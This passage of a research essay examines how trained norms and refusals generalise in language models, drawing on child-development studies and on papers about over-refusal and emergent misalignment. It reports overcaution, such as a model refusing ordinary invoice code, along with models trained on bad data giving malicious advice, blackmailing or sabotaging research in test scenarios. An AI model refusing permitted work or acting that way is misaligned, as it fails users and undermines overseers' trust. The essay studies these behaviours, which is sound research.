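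Norms can also apply to some groups of people and not others. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) studied how children infer what a group's members should do from what the group does, and the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes their research. Children and adults learned that two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, differed in harmless ways, such as which music they listened to, and then judged a Hibble who did what Glerks usually do. Children aged 4 to 13 tended to disapprove, though less with age, and adults did not show the same pattern. Children were also less negative when the researchers had talked about what "this one" listens to instead of what Hibbles listen to.

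The children extended a norm by kind, although nobody had told them there was one. Children may do this with any kind, not just social groups. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* tested 747 children and adults, and the children also said it was wrong for members of invented animal kinds to behave unlike the rest of their kind. Extending a norm by kind can therefore also produce false alarms, such as disapproval of a Hibble with unusual taste in music.

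Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, questioned whether people automatically assume that a norm stops at the edge of a group. They showed 480 adults an island, which for most of them was home to two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The adults saw four ribbon-wearers from one group and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then judged whether ribbon-wearers from the other group were breaking it too.

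The size principle implies that the answer should depend on how large the first group is. If the group makes up 20% of the island, each example is five times as probable under a rule for that group alone as under a rule for everyone, so four examples favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80%, four examples favour the narrow rule by only 2.4 to 1. The table compares adults with a learner who initially considers the two rules equally likely.

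| Share of the island in the group shown breaking the rule | Probability that the rule covers both groups, for an unbiased learner | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Adults adjusted for group size in the right direction, but they applied the rule to the other group more often than the unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards inclusive rules. However, a fixed bias doesn't fit the numbers well. Adults would have to start out thinking an inclusive rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one to produce the answers in the 20% condition, but only about twice as likely in the 80% condition. They probably also gave the four examples less weight than they have in the formula.

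Partington and colleagues also ran the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to the first group on 33% of trials when that group was small and on 18% when it was large. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone in both cases. This differs from what Roberts and colleagues found, perhaps because the children in their study heard general statements about groups, while the children here saw individuals break a rule.

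The size principle could also explain why a model misses the peanut recipe, without any appeal to thematic association. If every harmful request in training involves a well-known poison, a learner could reasonably infer that the rule covers only well-known poisons, and more examples of the same sort would strengthen that inference. Failing to refuse the recipe therefore doesn't show that the model learned by association. It would be better evidence if the model also refused the novelist, because a narrow rule against using well-known poisons on people would not cover that request.

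However, the size principle assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids. Developers may use requests about arsenic because these are easy to collect, in which case the absence of peanuts from the examples is weak evidence about what the rule covers. A learner that knew the examples were chosen this way should narrow the rule less.

### When someone states the rule

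Current language models can read a rule and reason about whether it applies. If a developer writes "do not help anyone poison another person", the model may not need to compare a request with past examples. In that case, the premise that models learn norms from examples matters much less.

Research on people suggests that explicit rules help most with categories that are hard to learn from examples. Gentner and Kurtz describe an experiment by Kloos and Sloutsky in which people learned categories from an artificial world. Those who only observed category members learned entity categories better than relational ones, which they learned extremely poorly. Those given an explicit rule instead learned the relational categories better.

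But a rule does not list the cases it covers. The sentence about poisoning doesn't mention peanuts, so the model still has to recognise that the rule covers the recipe. This can be hard even for people who know what a word means. Gentner and Kurtz report that people agreed less about what belongs in categories such as weapons and tools than about what belongs in categories such as birds and trees.

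This reply is correct, but it defends only part of the argument. A model can recognise the recipe as a case of poisoning by reasoning that peanuts would make the housemate ill, that the person asking knows this, and that hiding the peanuts would stop the housemate from avoiding them. None of these steps requires peanuts to resemble arsenic or to occur in the same texts as arsenic. A model that reasons this way could apply the rule correctly even if its representations lean heavily towards thematic relations.

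The lean would still matter if the model failed to retrieve the rule. Gentner and Kurtz cite a large body of research in which people were mostly reminded of past cases that were similar overall, including on the surface, and seldom of cases that shared only a relation. A request for a recipe looks like other requests for recipes, so the model might answer it as one because the rule was available but not salient.

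A researcher can distinguish a failure to recognise the case from a failure to think of the rule by asking the model for the recipe in one conversation and, in another, asking whether providing it would break the rule. If the model answers yes but provides the recipe when nobody mentions the rule, its knowledge of what counts as poisoning is adequate. Developers could then do more by getting the model to check its rules than by changing how it represents peanuts.

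### What each kind of spread predicts

Gentner and Klibanoff's task with the scissors, the pencil and the paper is a useful template, because each option matches the examples in only one way. A similar test for norms would start with a model that has learned from examples to refuse requests to poison people with well-known poisons. It would then need new requests that are related to the examples by association alone, by kind alone or by role alone:

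| New request | If the norm spreads by association | If it spreads by kind | If it spreads by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene in a crime novel where a detective questions the dead man's heirs | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| How to store windscreen-washer fluid, which is toxic, in a garage | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| A recipe in which a housemate with a peanut allergy won't notice the peanuts | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

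The toxicology question would not separate association from kind, since cyanide is both a poison and a familiar part of murder stories. The test would need many requests of each type, because a model could refuse any one for an unrelated reason. The researcher should also give the model the same requests before training, along with harmless requests in similar wording, such as one for a recipe in which a fussy child won't notice the carrots. Most models would probably show some mixture, so the result would be three increases in the refusal rate rather than a single answer.

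Changing the training examples would test this further. If a norm spreads by association, adding more requests about arsenic and cyanide should make the model refuse more crime fiction. If the model instead follows the size principle, the same examples should narrow the norm, and the model should refuse less of everything except requests to use well-known poisons on people. If the model can learn the role, adding harmful requests that involve other means, such as tampering with someone's medicine, should make it refuse the peanut recipe more often without making it refuse the detective scene more often. If it refuses both more often, the varied examples have probably taught it a broader topic instead.

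## How trained norms spread in language models

Researchers have measured how refusals, bad advice and other trained behaviours spread beyond the training examples, and some of their controls help distinguish spread by association, by kind and by role. But no one seems to have published a direct comparison of the three, like the test with the detective scene, the washer fluid and the peanut recipe.

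A behaviour that seems to spread by thematic association could have other causes. The model may have learned to imitate the type of speaker who would give the training answers. It may be responding to surface features, such as a word or the form of a question. Or the training may have rewarded something broader than developers intended, such as refusing in general.

### Refusing harmless requests

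In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test of mistaken refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explains that the test has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests, so refusing a safe prompt counts as a mistake.

More recent rates of mistaken refusal depend heavily on how researchers choose the prompts. The rate was only 4.5% in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors*. But in *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search that repeatedly generated new prompts, looking for harmless ones that a model would refuse. The search ended with 75 prompts for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini refused all of theirs, Gemini 3 refused 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 1%. These figures show how easily the search found mistaken refusals, so they don't measure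 how often users encounter them.

In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task because the functions had names like "purchaseVoucher" and "getInvoiceList". It warned the user about accessing financial data without authorisation. Invoices and vouchers play a part in fraud, so the refusal could reflect thematic association, but the model could also have reacted to the words alone.

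*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, on scenarios in which a change of context should change the answer. On average, the models failed to adapt in 32.4% of the safety scenarios but only 15.1% of the commonsense ones. A general weakness at using context can't explain this difference. The models could be giving an alarming subject more weight than the details, though the safety scenarios may also have been harder.

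Researchers disagree about what causes mistaken refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) lists several proposals, including that models give too much weight to particular harmful words and that the requests themselves are ambiguous.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied the cause by fine-tuning small open models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For instance, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o also wrote three further versions of each request, each less like the original.

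The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with little safety training refused these harmless requests, before and after fine-tuning.

| Harmless request | Before | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and general harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, rest unchanged | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Reworded | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Some details dropped | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Vague | 2% | 96% | 45% |

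The last column fits the thematic explanation fairly well. Rewording the request while keeping the cabinet, the office and the documents made almost no difference to refusals, so the exact words can't have mattered much. Refusals fell when the request was as vague as asking how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". If the norm had spread by role, the model should have answered all of these requests, because nobody in them is stealing anything.

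However, the models also refused requests unrelated to the harmful ones. After fine-tuning on refusals and general harmless examples, the same version of Llama refused 96% of a set of mathematics problems. Theft and arithmetic share no setting, so much of what the model learned was probably a general tendency to refuse. Only refusals beyond what that tendency would produce can count as evidence of thematic spread. To measure them, researchers would need to compare the filing-cabinet requests with unrelated harmless requests of the same length and form.

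In other cases, the spread seems to depend on the form of the question. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2 with public training data. About 250 of the training examples correct false claims about inventions in questions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. When asked in the same form when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he did not invent it.

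Tülu 3 also sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' language models, including Claude. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples are about its own identity. The error looks like spread by kind, from one language model to others, but it could also come from surface features, because questions about Claude have the same form as questions about Tülu 3. Asking Tülu 3 who made a well-known car would help separate the two explanations. If it named Ai2 again, the form of the question would be the more likely cause.

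### From insecure code to malicious answers

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on tasks that seem unrelated. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models began to give malicious answers to general questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

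The educational version is an especially useful control because it keeps the insecure code but changes the reason for writing it. If the model had extended its training to things associated with insecure code, such as hacking and crime, the educational examples should have had much the same effect. The result fits better with the model inferring what the speaker is like, because someone who gives a user flawed code without saying so is careless or hostile, while someone who writes it for a lesson is neither.

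Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of several areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these areas made it give misaligned answers on a separate set of 44 prompts, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

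Car maintenance and bank robbery are different kinds of things, and they rarely occur in the same events. The correct answers covered the same subjects as the wrong ones, so the subject can't be the cause of the misalignment. Fine-tuning also probably did more than weaken the model's safety training, since a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

In some of these experiments, researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's own answers, to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate advice. This explains why the model gave bad advice about cars, but not why it became malicious in other areas. The models' written reasoning may help explain this, because those rewarded for bad advice mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona" more often than those rewarded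 for good advice.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features and found those whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's representations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. These interventions show that the model uses this information, which decoding alone could not establish.

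Similar evidence comes from other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adjusting single features in four open models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that the relevant directions exist before any fine-tuning on bad behaviour.

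The name "toxic persona" may be too specific. A feature that is active on a villain's speech might represent the villain, or it might represent crime stories in general, which would be a thematic grouping. Villains and detectives appear in the same stories but play opposite parts, so researchers could test whether the feature is also active when the detective speaks. Vetter and colleagues traced their features to web documents about villains and domination, which fits either interpretation. They also concluded that relevant content alone is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure or phrasing of the responses matters too, which counts against a purely thematic explanation.

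Repairing a misaligned model provides further evidence that the subject of the training data matters little. Wang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The subject did have some influence, since the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

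### How far bad behaviour spreads

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to their training prompts. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply turns a model into a villain, which should make it behave badly everywhere. The paper tested 822 prompts to which a model could plausibly give a harmful answer, and used the model's representations before fine-tuning to measure how far each was from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

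These correlations make the pattern look stronger than it would for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model. More importantly, the distance between two prompts doesn't show how they are related. They can be close because they share a subject, a type of request or a form.

Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code. For example, a question about donating blood became a function that returned the same wrong answer. Presenting the content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested. The test questions resembled requests for advice more than requests for code, so this is good evidence that surface features affect how far bad behaviour spreads.

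Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. When they told four models to act evil, instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged only −0.08. But the correlation was 0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for OLMo, and fine-tuning OLMo on insecure code gave almost the same correlation (−0.65). So the comparison doesn't consistently distinguish a persona from the effects of fine-tuning.

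Their evidence against a single evil persona is better. In the representations of a model trained on insecure code, they found a direction linked to its misalignment. When they removed this direction from a version of the same model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

A model could also have a persona that it adopts only in some contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the effects of fine-tuning in one context spread more broadly when the model's persona in that context is closer to its default persona. This would fit both the persona features and the effect of distance.

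Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured spread between subjects. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), then compared how often the behaviour occurred on the training subject and on others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A larger β means that the behaviour on the other subject rises faster as the model learns it on the training subject.

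A single line closely fitted the results from all five models when they were trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on DIY questions (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a typical R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

Models that learned sycophancy from legal questions showed it about as often on questions about finance, security and sport. If it had spread by thematic association, it should have been more common in finance than in sport, because law and finance both deal with contracts and debts. The models seem to have learned a way of treating the user that has little to do with the subject. Unsafe advice spread less completely, so the subject may matter more for that behaviour. But all the test questions asked for advice or information, and this shared form could have helped both behaviours spread.

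Mukherjee and colleagues found that they could limit the spread of unsafe advice by training only a model's last layers. When they trained only the first three layers on medical advice, β for DIY questions was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of DIY questions. If further training raised the medical rate to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to about 36% with the larger β and 26% with the smaller one. Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalising large weights, had much less effect on β. Training only the last layers did not reduce the spread of sycophancy.

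### Old bird names

Training data can have a broad effect without containing bad behaviour. In research on what they call weird generalization, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) says that the model then began to act as though it were in the 19th century.

Thematic association could explain this, because texts that use the old names also mention steamships and telegraphs. But the model could also have inferred that the speaker lives in the 19th century, since few people today would use those names. Training on answers in which a present-day historian gives both names and says when the old one was in use could distinguish the two explanations. These answers would keep the association between the old names and the period, but the speaker would clearly be modern.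 If the model did not then act as though it were in the past, the inference about the speaker would be the better explanation. Educational examples of insecure code separate the subject from the speaker in much the same way.

A model that had learned by association might also mention steamships more often but still give the correct year. A model imitating a 19th-century speaker should get the year wrong even when the question has nothing to do with birds or old technology. The reported change in which period the model treats as the present therefore fits the speaker explanation better.

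People are not good at foreseeing such effects. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict what behaviour each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the datasets were chosen because their effects are hard to foresee, so researchers would probably do better with ordinary data. But ordinary-looking data can have surprising effects too. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic traced an increase in dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset meant to teach business skills.

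### When an irrelevant word affects the answer

The clearest evidence of association is what Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call semantic leakage, in which irrelevant information in a prompt affects a model's answer. For example, a model that reads that a man likes yellow may say that he drives a school bus. Their paper, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, reports the effect in 13 models.

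This might be a poor guess about the man rather than an effect of association, because someone's tastes can reveal something about his job. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this by giving the taste to someone else. In one prompt, Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. The researchers compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the koalas, and counted how often the answer from the koala prompt was closer in meaning to "koala". Without leakage, this would happen about half the time.

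All nine models stayed above 50% when the prompt was about two different people, and four of them showed more leakage than with one person. Inferences about Henry's character can't explain the two-person results, because the question was about Michael.

Chen and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, so their results can't distinguish thematic from taxonomic relations. "Eucalyptus leaves" and the name of another animal would both count as leakage.

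Another of their experiments compares association with role. They told the models that someone had either shopped at a place such as a cosmetics store or merely walked past it, then asked them to guess the person's gender. Walking past a shop gives someone no role in what happens there, yet walking past a place or thing associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the items, which also included occupations and sports, merely being present in the scene had 73% of the effect of direct involvement.

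The models may have had some reason to use this information, since writers who mention that someone walked past a shop often mean it to matter. A prompt saying that a computer had picked the shop at random could rule this out. Most of the nine models were also small, and the most capable was Gemini 2.5 Flash. But larger models may have the same problem, since *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) mentions a 2025 analysis by Smilga in which larger models leaked more.

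Semantic leakage shows that association can influence what a model writes, but not that norms learned in training spread the same way. Leakage could still affect how a model applies a norm. A model that understands the rule against poisoning might refuse the novelist because the word "poison" makes a refusal more likely, just as "koala" makes certain foods more likely.

### Examples that differ only in what is allowed

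If a model refuses harmless requests because they share a subject with harmful ones, developers can train it on pairs of requests about the same subject, one acceptable and one not. The subject then doesn't help predict which requests to refuse.

Xue and colleagues tried this with 248 harmless examples, which they made by removing the harm from their harmful training requests. They compared the results with those from about 22,000 general harmless examples. The table shows the results for the same version of Llama 3.

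| Test | Before training | Refusals and general examples | Refusals and matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples worked much better, although there were far fewer of them. They were about subjects such as filing cabinets, not arithmetic, yet the model nearly stopped refusing mathematics problems. This may be because a model trained on the general examples can do well by learning what those examples look like and refusing everything else. With matched examples, it has to learn something closer to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

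Xue and colleagues write that the remedy brought refusals below their original level, but the rates in the table are all higher than before training. The model also refused fewer of the harmful requests. These results come from small models that started with little safety training, so the rates are weak evidence about products that people use.

Murray and colleagues found that contrasting examples can also correct a model's tendency to respond to the form of a question. Adding examples in which the model accepts true claims about inventions made it less likely to reject other true claims, and so did removing the examples in which it rejects false ones. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

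Developers can also write contrasting examples from scratch. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including figures of speech, historical discussion and crimes in fiction. It keeps only prompts that the model being trained has already answered properly at least once. This filter removes unreliable examples, but may also remove the prompts the model most needs training on.

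Harmless examples on a familiar subject mainly teach a model where a norm stops applying. They may not help it recognise harm on a subject absent from its training, so developers have to test that separately.

### Training on the reasons for a rule

Developers can train a model on explanations of why it should behave a certain way, as well as on examples of the behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from pursuing goals in fictional scenarios by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research.

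Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to explain why in the new answers. Training on the best set of these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

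Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Only 3 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with about 85 million tokens of the blackmail-like scenarios.

This is some of the best evidence that a norm can spread beyond the subject and setting of its examples. The training conversations were about problems such as a copyright dispute, and the model only gave advice. In the tests, it acted on its own behalf and could use software tools, so association with the setting would help little. The training and test cases share something more like a role, because in both someone is tempted to break a norm to reach a goal.

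Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to the dilemmas to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The dilemmas had the same subjects either way, so the quality of the answers must have made the difference.

It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. Rewriting an answer can improve the advice as well as the explanation, and answers with more reasoning may also suggest a more thoughtful speaker. A stricter test would keep the advice and length the same but replace the reasons with irrelevant ones. If the model improved just as much, the content of the original reasons would not be the cause.

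Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the effect of training again spread beyond its subject. However, this result is at least as consistent with the models inferring a type of character as with their understanding the reasons for good behavior.

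Other developers are working on similar methods. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it is exploring ways to train models on why its principles matter. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to check its draft answers against written principles and revise the drafts. The principles change from one training example to the next, so the model has to learn how to apply a principle rather than memorise a fixed set. This training could help with requests like the peanut recipe, where the model may not recall the rule.
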